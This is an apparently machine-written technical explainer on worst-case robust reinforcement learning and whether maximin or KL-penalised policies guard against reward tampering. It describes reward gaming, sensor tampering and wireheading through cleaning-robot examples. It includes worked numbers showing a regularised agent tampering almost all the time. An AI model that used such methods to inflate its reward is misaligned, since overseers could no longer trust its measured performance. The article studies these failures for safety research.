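# Worst-case robustness and guarantees against reward tampering in reinforcement learning

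## What do "worst-case policy" and "reward tampering" mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The designers decide how the reward is calculated, and they hope that an agent that collects a lot of it will also do the job they had in mind. Much AI safety research is about how an agent can collect a lot of reward without doing that job.

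Designers often do not know exactly which reward function (the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action) would express what they want. They can then build an agent that follows a worst-case policy, which does as well as possible under the worst reward function the agent might face. This policy comes with a proof that the agent's score will not fall below a certain level. Reward tampering is a different problem, in which an agent raises its reward by influencing the sensors, wires or code that produce it, without doing the job. Tampering makes the rewards too high, and it is far from obvious how a proof about the lowest possible score would help with that.

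### A cleaning robot as a decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state.

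For example, a cleaning robot is in a room with three patches of dirt. Each step of sweeping removes one patch, and no new dirt arrives. The state is the number of patches left. A dirt sensor faces the floor, and the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step that begins with a clean floor and 0 at every other step. The sensible policy is to sweep three times and then wait.

To score a policy, the theory adds up its rewards over an endless run of steps and gives each step γ times the weight of the one before. Without a discount the sum can grow without limit, and then there is no comparing one policy with another. The choice of γ also settles how farsighted the best policy is, as *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains. In the notation of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, the discounted return is

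J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over chance events. The factor 1 − γ is a convenience that makes a steady reward of 1 come out as a return of 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot earns nothing at steps 0, 1 and 2 and then 1 for ever after, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729.

The same figure has a second reading. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The robot spends shares of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 sweeping, and the remaining 0.729 waiting on a clean floor. Multiply each share by the reward for that state and action, add up, and the result is the return again:

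J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

Because the policy and the room affect the expected return only through the shares, someone who is unsure about the reward can hold the shares fixed and try different reward functions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, recover the policy from the shares by dividing each share by the total for its state.

### True, proxy and observed reward

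So far the robot has had one reward function. In practice there are three to keep apart.

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designers want. Nobody may ever have written it down, and the agent may never see it. For the robot, let it be 1 whenever the whole floor is clean, including the part under the rug. A proxy reward is a function that the designers use in training because they think it approximates the true one. No sensor sees through a rug, so suppose they settle for 1 whenever the open floor is free of dirt. The observed reward is the number that actually arrives at the learning algorithm, by way of a lens, a wire and some code. Once the robot has finished what it is doing, the rewards per step might look like this:

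| What happens | True reward | Proxy reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sweeps the dirt into its bin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot pushes the dirt under the rug | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot tapes over the sensor and leaves the dirt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot sweeps properly, but the lens has a smear on it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the rug takes two steps and the tape takes one, the observed return is 0.729 for honest sweeping, 0.81 for the rug and 0.9 for the tape. The true return of both shortcuts is zero.

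Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy that fits the goal for the ordinary behaviour they have in mind, which is how they can end up rewarding a robot for hiding dirt. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a fair stand-in for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Likewise, if robots put dirt in their bins, a clean open floor means the whole floor is clean. But a small omission can spoil a proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is harmless, because it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

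*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduced the corrupt-reward MDP to model the gap between true and observed reward. It adds to an ordinary MDP a corruption function, which turns the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes there. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is, and leaves the reward unchanged in most other rooms.

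### Three ways to choose under uncertainty

An uncertainty set U is the set of reward functions (or of whole environments) that the agent treats as possible. What it contains depends on what the designers know. Regan and Boutilier put upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state and action, and tighten them by asking the user yes-or-no questions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite list of MDPs, which may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the set of reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy reward on the behaviour of a trusted policy.

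A narrow band around the proxy is a poor choice when the concern is tampering. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, and Everitt and colleagues (2017) reject the assumption that errors in observed reward are small, because all their examples violate it.

Now suppose that the cleaning robot's designers have specified the reward for cleanliness correctly but do not know how much the household minds the noise. Each step of sweeping reduces the reward by c, and they know only that c lies between 0 and 3. The return of sweeping is then 0.729 − 0.271c, which falls from 0.729 when c is 0 to −0.084 when c is 3. Staying put returns 0 whatever c is, so the better choice depends on a value the designers do not know.

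It could maximise expected return, which requires a probability p(R) for each reward function:

max over π of Σ p(R) · J(π, R)

If every cost from 0 to 3 is equally likely, sweeping averages about 0.32 and the robot sweeps. But this choice depends on the probabilities. If the designers had put the average cost above 2.69, the robot would stay where it is.

A maximin policy does without probabilities. Its lowest expected return over U is as high as possible:

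max over π of ( min over R in U of J(π, R) )

That lowest return is the policy's guaranteed value for every member of U. Here the worst case for sweeping is −0.084, so the maximin policy leaves the dirt on the floor, with a guaranteed value of 0. The guarantee always depends on what U contains. If the designers could rule out costs above 2, sweeping would return at least 0.187 and would become the maximin policy.

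The third criterion looks at regret, which is how much less a policy earns than the best policy for the reward function that turns out to be real. Minimax regret makes the largest possible regret as small as possible:

min over π of ( max over R in U of [ max over π′ of J(π′, R) − J(π, R) ] )

If c can take any value up to 3, the robot's regret from sweeping is at most 0.084. Its regret from staying put can reach 0.729, which happens if nobody minded the noise. Minimax regret therefore favours sweeping of the two policies, although a robot that chose between them at random, with suitable probabilities, could reduce its maximum regret slightly further.

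The example is designed to make maximin look too cautious, but the pattern is common. Lutz and colleagues describe minimax regret as the less conservative criterion, even though most work on robust MDPs has used maximin. Regan and Boutilier explain that minimax regret, unlike maximin, penalises a policy under some reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function. Maximin has the practical advantage that it splits into smaller problems step by step, which minimax regret does not seem to do.

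### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) distinguishes two ways to collect more reward than the designers intended. Reward gaming means exploiting a flaw in a reward function without changing how reward is produced. Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the observed reward instead of doing the task. The robot with the tape is tampering, whereas the robot with the rug is gaming, since its sensor works as designed.

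*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that could either game its reward or tamper with it. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it may make messes to clean, which is gaming. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, which is tampering. The paper also notes that tampering is hard to rule out altogether, because even something as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act broadly enough can in principle reach that hardware.

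*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of reward tampering. An agent may alter the reward function itself. For example, a bug in a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and so potentially write their own score. An agent may also falsify the reward function's input. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stops driving.

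Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise. If the state of the MDP records the effects of tampering, a reward function could forbid all of it, and the tape is then just something a careless reward function failed to forbid. Everitt and colleagues (2021) concede much of this. In their account, whether an act is tampering depends on which part of the world one regards as the reward function and on what the designers assumed about it, and a standard MDP contains neither. The objection is formally correct, but it matters little in practice because people who build a robot generally know which part of it is the sensor. The distinction is also useful for choosing remedies. A more accurate reward function is a cure for gaming, but tampering bypasses or changes the function, so Leike and colleagues look instead to the integrity of the software, the hardware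 and the human feedback.

"Wireheading" is used less consistently. The term goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a lever compulsively and neglected to eat. The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct interference with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm, which excludes fooling a sensor. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) also includes corrupted observations and beliefs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) applies it to any manipulation of the measurement process.

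Stuart Armstrong's definition in *Defining AI wireheading* is broader still, and counts any takeover of a narrow measurement channel as wireheading. In his example, an AI has the task of raising air pressure. It would be wireheading if it built small pressurised domes around the world's barometers, but not if it filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because that changes the world on the same scale as the goal. He admits that the domes could grow and merge until nobody could say where the wireheading stopped.

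From here on, wireheading means reward tampering that sets the observed reward to its maximum. The tape is an example, but a robot that made its sensor slightly less sensitive to dirt would be tampering without wireheading. The term "reward hacking" is best avoided where precision matters, because Leike and colleagues use it for both gaming and tampering, whereas *Alignment Tampering* (2026) contrasts it with tampering.

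### When the reward is higher than the guarantee

In the earlier example where the robot's noise penalty is at most 2 per step, the guaranteed value of sweeping is 0.187, so the robot sweeps. Its return equals that value only if the household minds the noise as much as the designers thought possible. Any reward function with a lower penalty is favourable, meaning that the policy's return under it is above the guaranteed value. If nobody minds the noise, the return is 0.729.

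In that case the true reward is higher than the worst case the agent planned for, which is harmless. But the observed reward can also look favourable because something has inflated it without changing the true reward. If the sensor jams on "no dirt" from the first step, the observed return of sweeping rises by 0.271, though the floor gets clean no sooner.

An agent that sees only the reward it receives cannot tell these cases apart. When the robot in the shower sees a high reward, the shower may be corrupting it. Equally, the shower reward may be sound and the reward for another activity, such as baking cakes, may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues (2017) conclude that the robot cannot know which without further information. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a similar conclusion about an idealised advanced agent. It may conclude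 that the sending of the reward itself pleased its makers, and no observation can refute that.

The maximin guarantee still holds, but it is only a lower bound on the true return of one policy. A robot that stops sweeping to tape over its sensor is no longer following that policy, and its true return drops from at least 0.187 to 0. Worse, if the uncertainty set describes the rewards the agent might receive rather than the candidates for the true reward, taping over the sensor is an effective way to meet the guarantee. The open questions are how an agent built for the worst case behaves when its reward turns out to be high, and whether anything in its worst-case reasoning keeps it from tampering with the sensor.

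## What does a maximin policy guarantee against an adversarial reward function?

The maximin criterion describes a game between two players. The agent commits to a policy, and an adversary that knows the policy then picks the reward function in the uncertainty set that gives the policy the lowest return. The adversary is imaginary and represents the designers' ignorance. The policy will earn at least as much under any other reward function in the set as it does against the adversary.

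In a simple game with one state and two actions, A and B, the adversary chooses between two reward functions. R1 gives 2 for A and 1 for B, and R2 gives 1 for A and 2 for B. If the agent always chooses the same action, the adversary picks the function that gives 1 for that action, so the return is 1. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step, its expected return is 1.5 under either function. If it chooses A with probability x, its expected return is 1 + x under R1 and 2 − x under R2, and the smaller of the two is largest when x is 1/2.

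An agent that knows its reward function never needs to randomize, since some deterministic policy is always optimal. Randomizing between A and B helps here because they have different worst cases. The cleaning robot with the noise penalty didn't need to randomize, because the highest penalty is the worst case for every policy that sweeps.

### The linear programme

A larger MDP can have an astronomical number of deterministic policies to mix, but occupancy measures keep the problem manageable, because the return is linear in them. For a finite list of reward functions Rᵢ, the maximin problem is to make t as large as possible subject to

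Σ μ(s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a) ≥ t, for every Rᵢ in U

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ν(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · μ(s′, a′), for every state s

μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

where ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The first line makes t a return that no reward function in the set can undercut. The second contains what Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call the Bellman flow constraints. They rule out shares of time that no policy could produce, because an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The sweeping robot spends a share of 0.081 with one patch of dirt left, for instance, which is 0.9 times the 0.09 it spends with two. Every line is linear, so standard software finds the best t and the policy that achieves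 it.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum studied this problem in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), using costs in place of rewards. A robot has to cross a mapped building while an opponent tries to watch it with sensors the robot cannot detect. Each sensor placement makes some locations costly. In one example, the opponent can put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, which gives 32 placements. The robot's best plan is to choose randomly among several routes, and the opponent's best plan puts 99% of the probability on four placements. The same calculation works without an opponent. For example, a welding robot might face three judges who care about speed, power consumption and precision, any of whom can reject it. The robot should then maximise its lowest score.

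McMahan and colleagues also found a faster way to compute the maximin policy. Their algorithm solves a small game with a few policies and a few cost functions, adds each player's best reply to the other's current mixture, and repeats. On a map with 92 possible sensor placements, this took 18 seconds, compared with almost two and a half hours for the whole linear programme. The adversary's best reply gives the current policy's guarantee, and the agent's best reply gives an upper limit on what any policy could guarantee, so the difference between them is the most that the guarantee could still improve. Stopping early therefore still gives a valid guarantee, though a lower one.

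The literature on robust MDPs has mostly studied the harder case of uncertain transition probabilities. It usually assumes that the adversary can choose separately in each state, a condition called rectangularity, which lets the problem be solved step by step. Uncertain rewards do not require this assumption, because the return is linear in the rewards. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) show in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that using the step-by-step method anyway gives the answer for a larger uncertainty set, the smallest rectangular one that contains the original. The result can be much too cautious. Similarly, in the two-action game, an adversary that could set each action's reward separately would set both to 1, and the guaranteed value would fall from 1.5 to 1.

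### What the theorem says

Suppose that the adversary can also mix. The average of R1 and R2 gives 1.5 for both actions, so no policy can get more than 1.5 against it. The coin-tossing policy and this averaged reward function form a saddle point, in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that one exists whenever the uncertainty set is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that it contains every average of its members. It then makes no difference who moves first:

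max over π of ( min over R in U of J(π, R) ) = min over R in U of ( max over π of J(π, R) )

A maximin policy is therefore also an optimal policy for one particular reward function, the least generous one in the set.

If the true reward belongs to U, and the transition probabilities and starting distribution match those in the programme, then the maximin policy's expected true return is at least t, and no policy that chooses its actions without observing the rewards can guarantee more.

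The first condition, that the true reward is in U, matters most. If the true reward is outside U but differs from some member by at most 0.1 everywhere, the guarantee drops by at most 0.1. If it is far from every member, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Grand-Clément proves that when the transitions are uncertain as well as the rewards, and the reward may depend on the next state, finding the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. This holds even when the uncertainty sets are convex and rectangular. For such sets, the problem becomes tractable if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Also, a policy that is maximin from one starting state may not be maximin from another.

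The guarantee is also about expected return, which averages over chance, including the agent's own coin tosses. An agent that tossed the coin once and stuck with the result would have the same expected return of 1.5, but with probability 1/2 it would get a reward of 1 at every step forever.

An agent that sees its rewards can sometimes beat the maximin value. If R1 and R2 are the only possible reward functions, it can choose its first action at random, then switch actions if it gets 1 and repeat the action if it gets 2. It expects 1.5 at the first step and gets 2 at every later step, for a return of 1.95 when γ is 0.9. Grand-Clément shows that this advantage disappears when the set of reward functions is convex, because the adversary can then choose the average of R1 and R2, and the agent has nothing useful to learn from its rewards. The 0.45 gain over the maximin value also requires the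 observed reward to be the true reward, which the basic guarantee does not.

### Constants, scales and the all-zero reward

Adding 10 to both values of R2 gives 11 for A and 12 for B. An agent that knew R2 was the true reward would behave as before, because adding a constant to a reward function does not change which policies are best, but the maximin policy does change. R1 is now the worst case whatever the agent does, so the agent always chooses A, with a guaranteed value of 2. R2 no longer affects the choice, even though B still has the higher value under R2. Adding 1 to both values of R2, or doubling them, would have been enough.

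Each reward function on its own has an arbitrary zero and unit. Maximin compares returns across reward functions, so someone has to decide how their zeros and units line up. This is a serious problem when the reward functions come from different sources, and the designers may never have thought about it.

With some sets of reward functions, the maximin criterion also fails to rule out any policy. If no reward is ever negative and the set contains the function that is zero everywhere, then every policy has a worst case of exactly 0, so every policy is maximin, including one that tapes over the dirt sensor. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that a maximin policy can be dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well under every reward function in the set and better under some. If the set is finite, at least one maximin policy is not dominated, and choosing the maximin policy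 with the highest total return across the set will find one, but the maximin criterion itself does not require this.

The choice of distance can also make a set of reward functions uninformative. Gadot and colleagues study sets of all reward functions within a distance α of a proxy. If distance means the largest error in any one state and action, the adversary deducts α everywhere. All policies lose the same amount, so the policy that is best for the proxy is also the maximin policy, and worst-case planning lowers only the guaranteed return. If distance is the square root of the summed squared errors, the adversary deducts most where the agent spends most of its time, and the maximin policy spreads its time more evenly.

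### Comparison with a demonstrator

A constant cancels if the agent compares its return with that of some baseline policy under the same reward function. Minimax regret does this with the best policy for each reward function as the baseline. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used the policy of an expert whom the agent can watch, here called the demonstrator and written π_E:

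v* = max over π of ( min over R in U of [ J(π, R) − J(π_E, R) ] )

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-action game always chooses B. Compared with B, choosing A gains 1 under R1 and loses 1 under R2, with or without the extra 10, so the agent copies the demonstrator and v* is 0. The all-zero reward function also does less damage, because although it keeps v* at 0, a policy that does worse than the demonstrator under even one other reward function in the set is no longer maximin.

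Syed and Schapire assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. The designers know that each feature is good, but not how much it matters, so U contains every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The value v* is never negative. For any one set of weights, the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and the saddle point makes the order of moves irrelevant. With enough demonstrations, their algorithm finds a policy that satisfies, with high probability,

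true return ≥ demonstrator's true return + v* − ε

where ε covers errors in planning, the limited number and length of demonstrations, and any part of the true reward that the features cannot express. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown dynamics. It estimates the transitions that the demonstrator often makes and treats everything else as leading to a dead end.

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simple driving simulator, with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and going fast. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, averaging 2.23 collisions per second. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the demonstrator's behaviour, produced just as many collisions. The maximin policy drove at medium speed and had none. It could improve on the demonstrator because the designers had specified in advance that collisions are bad.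 When designers do not know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. That forces v* to zero, so the agent goes back to imitating the demonstrator and is guaranteed only to do as well.

Without a demonstrator, the algorithm is plain maximin. In the simulator it produced a policy that drove as fast as possible without risking a collision, but this sensible result depended on how the features were numbered. The collision and off-road features were 0 if the car collided or left the road, respectively, and 1/2 otherwise, while the three speeds counted as 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Safe driving has a lowest feature of 1/2 at both the slowest and medium speeds, so the criterion does not distinguish them. Renumbering the speeds as 0, 1/4 and 1/2 changes no preference under any set of weights, but it makes speed the lowest feature for safe driving.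 The maximin policy would then accept some collisions in order to go faster.

### A proxy reward as evidence

Where there is no demonstrator, the proxy reward can provide both an uncertainty set and a baseline. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the proxy as evidence about what its designer wanted, in the environment that the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write down a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in training, as judged by the true reward:

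P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp( β · true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training )

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward. The agent draws a sample of candidates and plans for the worst of them.

The test was a small grid world called Lavaland, where the designer rewarded a robot for reaching a target and preferred dirt to grass. Training contained no lava, so the proxy held no information about how the designer valued it, and reward functions that penalised lava heavily remained plausible. In the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava. An agent that optimised the proxy directly drove through the lava, while the agent that planned for the worst plausible reward function reliably avoided it in the simpler versions of the task. In the harder versions, the robot received only 50-dimensional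 observations. The method still worked well when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to those observations, but much less well when the proxy relied on a classifier trained without lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran into the problem with constants. If one of two actions has features of zero, their robot takes it unless the other is better under every sampled reward function. They concluded that "rewards need a reference point" and compared three. The first sets the value of the starting state to zero, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second compares each route with the other available routes. The third compares each route with the robot's average behaviour in training. It worked best, probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps.

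They also found that it was safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. Gadot and colleagues warn against this kind of extra caution, but here it compensated for a small sample. Whole-route planning needs a single sampled reward function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, whereas step-by-step planning can use a different one for each. Both methods consider only the sampled reward functions, and the true one may well not be among them. The caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

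### Fixing the constant and the scale

Subtracting a baseline removes arbitrary constants but leaves arbitrary scales. The set that Liu and colleagues use deals with both. Every reward function in it has the same mean and the same standard deviation on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy, as well as the same correlation r with the proxy. The all-zero function has no spread and so cannot belong. The common mean also turns a statement about returns into one about improvement. If the true reward is in the set, and a policy visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits, then

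J(π, R_true) − J(π_ref, R_true) ≥ r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

in units of the true reward's standard deviation. Here m is the policy's return under the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure departs from that of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often among three actions, and the proxy scores them at equal intervals as good, average and bad. Let r be 0.6. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action is guaranteed an improvement of only 0.17 standard deviations, because the true reward might rate the average action highest. If it takes the top action two-thirds of the time and the average action one-third of the time, the guarantee rises to 0.49. As in the game with R1 and R2, the mixture makes the agent's return independent of the unknown part of the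 reward.

In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than policies from Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, which penalises departure from the reference policy under a single proxy. The bound still depends on the designers' choice of r, and it fails completely for a policy that goes somewhere the reference policy never goes, because no correlation constrains the reward there and the adversary can make it arbitrarily low.

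## What guarantee comes from penalising departure from a reference policy?

The bound of Liu and colleagues gets weaker as a policy departs from a trusted reference policy. Developers of language models already discourage such departures in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. These scores are a proxy reward, and they are least reliable for answers unlike the ones the reward model learned from, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, the reference policy π₀.

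The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state it is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

with natural logarithms, which make the unit the nat. It is zero if the two policies agree, and large if π often takes actions that π₀ hardly ever takes. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) · R(a) − (1/β) · KL(π, π₀)

where R is the reward it trains on, and a small β means a strong penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(β · R(a)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

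This objective mentions no worst case and no uncertainty set, but it turns out to be a maximin problem.

### The adversary behind the penalty

The proof uses convex duality, the fact that a convex function is the highest of all the straight lines (or planes) that lie below it. For the KL penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues write this as

(1/β) · KL(π, π₀) = max over Δ of [ Σ π(a) · Δ(a) − (1/β) · ( Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) − 1 ) ]

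where Δ assigns a number to each action. Setting the derivative with respect to each Δ(a) to zero gives the maximum:

Δ(a) = (1/β) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

At this point the last bracket is zero, because the probabilities π(a) add up to 1, and what remains is the penalty.

The agent subtracts the penalty, so the maximum over Δ becomes a minimum in its objective:

max over π of min over Δ of [ Σ π(a) · ( R(a) − Δ(a) ) + (1/β) · ( Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) − 1 ) ]

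Now Δ(a) is the amount by which an adversary cuts the reward for action a, or raises it if Δ(a) is negative. The last term is the price the adversary pays. Brekelmans and colleagues show that a fixed limit on the changes does the same job as the price:

Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) ≤ 1

The modified reward functions R − Δ that respect this limit form the robust set. Every R′ in the set satisfies

Σ π(a) · R′(a) ≥ Σ π(a) · R(a) − (1/β) · KL(π, π₀)

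The agent maximises the right-hand side in training, so this quantity is also the policy's guaranteed value. In an MDP with many states, the limit applies in each state separately.

Suppose there are two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the reference policy chooses between them with equal probability, and β is 1. The best policy takes the better action with probability 0.574 and the other with probability 0.426. Its expected reward of 0.972 minus its penalty of 0.011 gives a guaranteed value of 0.961. In the worst case, the adversary lowers the better reward by 0.139 and raises the other by 0.161, so both become 0.961. The agent then gains nothing by changing its mixture, as in the coin-tossing game.

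The adversary has to raise one reward to cut the other. If it cut both by 0.1, the sum in the limit would be 1.105, which is too high. The guarantee therefore protects against errors in how the actions in a state compare with one another, but not against a reward that is too high for all of them.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a version of the duality for any convex penalty, including penalties on the occupancy measure. It also proves that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward function. This guarantee can be weak. In the example, the adversary's reward function gives the two actions equal rewards, so every policy is optimal for it.

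Planning for the worst case usually takes a lot of computation. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) uses the equivalence to show that, when rewards are uncertain, worst-case planning can take no longer than planning with a penalty. The paper then extends the method to uncertain transition probabilities, which require a penalty that also depends on the value function.

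Many algorithms have no explicit reference policy and instead reward randomness by adding an entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, also interpret this bonus as a game against an adversary. The bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform reference only by a constant, so it produces the same policy, but the constant affects the guarantee. In the two-action example, it raises the objective to 1.654, which is more than the policy earns even if nobody changes the rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the training reward then seems to lie outside its own robust set, and that this doesn't happen when the penalty is a divergence.

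*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, proves that for any set of reward functions there is a single reward whose entropy-regularised policy is a maximin policy for the set. But that reward is the logarithm of the maximin policy's action probabilities, so constructing it requires solving the maximin problem first.

### A rare action with a very high reward

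The agent now has a third action, which tampers with the reward. The reference policy takes this action with probability one in a million. The action's observed reward is 20 and its true reward is 0.

The agent weights each action by π₀(a) · exp(R(a)). For tampering, the weight is one millionth of e²⁰, or about 485. The two honest actions have a combined weight of 2.6. The agent therefore tampers with probability 0.995, and its true return is 0.005, compared with 0.95 for the reference policy.

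The theorem still holds and guarantees a return of at least 6.19 under every reward function in the robust set. But the adversary can cut the reward for tampering by at most log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so every function in the set assigns tampering a reward of more than 6. The set therefore excludes the true reward function, which assigns tampering a reward of 0.

Some guarantee remains even outside the set. Adding a constant to all the rewards brings any reward function into the robust set, and subtracting the constant again afterwards gives

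true return ≥ regularised objective − (1/β) · log Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a))

where Δ is now the difference between the observed and the true reward. Here the objective is 6.190 and the correction is 6.187, so the agent is guaranteed a true return of 0.003. The bound is correct and almost tight, but of no use to anyone.

A stronger penalty, with β at 0.5, reduces tampering to 1.3% of the time and raises the agent's guaranteed true return to 0.94. But the agent also learns very little. It prefers the better honest action by only 54 to 46, and its actual true return of 0.948 is slightly below the reference policy's. If tampering produced an observed reward of 40 instead of 20, the agent would again tamper more than 99% of the time, so the designers would have to know how high a tampered reward can go before choosing β.

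*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more abstract result of this kind, also with a KL penalty. However little information the designers give about the true reward, some proxy lets the agent improve on present performance if they constrain its capabilities enough. Without such a constraint, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers have specified the proxy in astronomical detail.

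### Errors with heavy tails

In the tampering example some value of β was safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that for some kinds of error a KL penalty of any strength leaves room for failure. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and they ask how often the reference policy produces extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally

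exp(t · x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In the tampering example, e²⁰ was large enough to outweigh a probability of one in a million. With a heavy tail, for any value of β, there are rare outcomes whose rewards are large enough to outweigh their low probability in the same way.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy return is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy return above M and a KL divergence below ε. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. Each such outcome is worth more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The divergence is roughly

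(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

which shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference policy, so that it exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that instead exceeds a million once in 100,000 answers adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats, and using a higher threshold to get the same gain would not reduce it.

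A policy with almost no divergence behaves almost exactly like the reference policy. If the true reward has a light tail, the policy's true return is therefore no higher than the reference policy's, even though its proxy return can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation doesn't improve the true return.

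The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy return and the divergence would both grow, which could allow real improvement. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once rare, extreme errors account for most of the proxy return, the agent can let its other answers get worse in order to make those errors more extreme, and it loses little proxy return by doing so.

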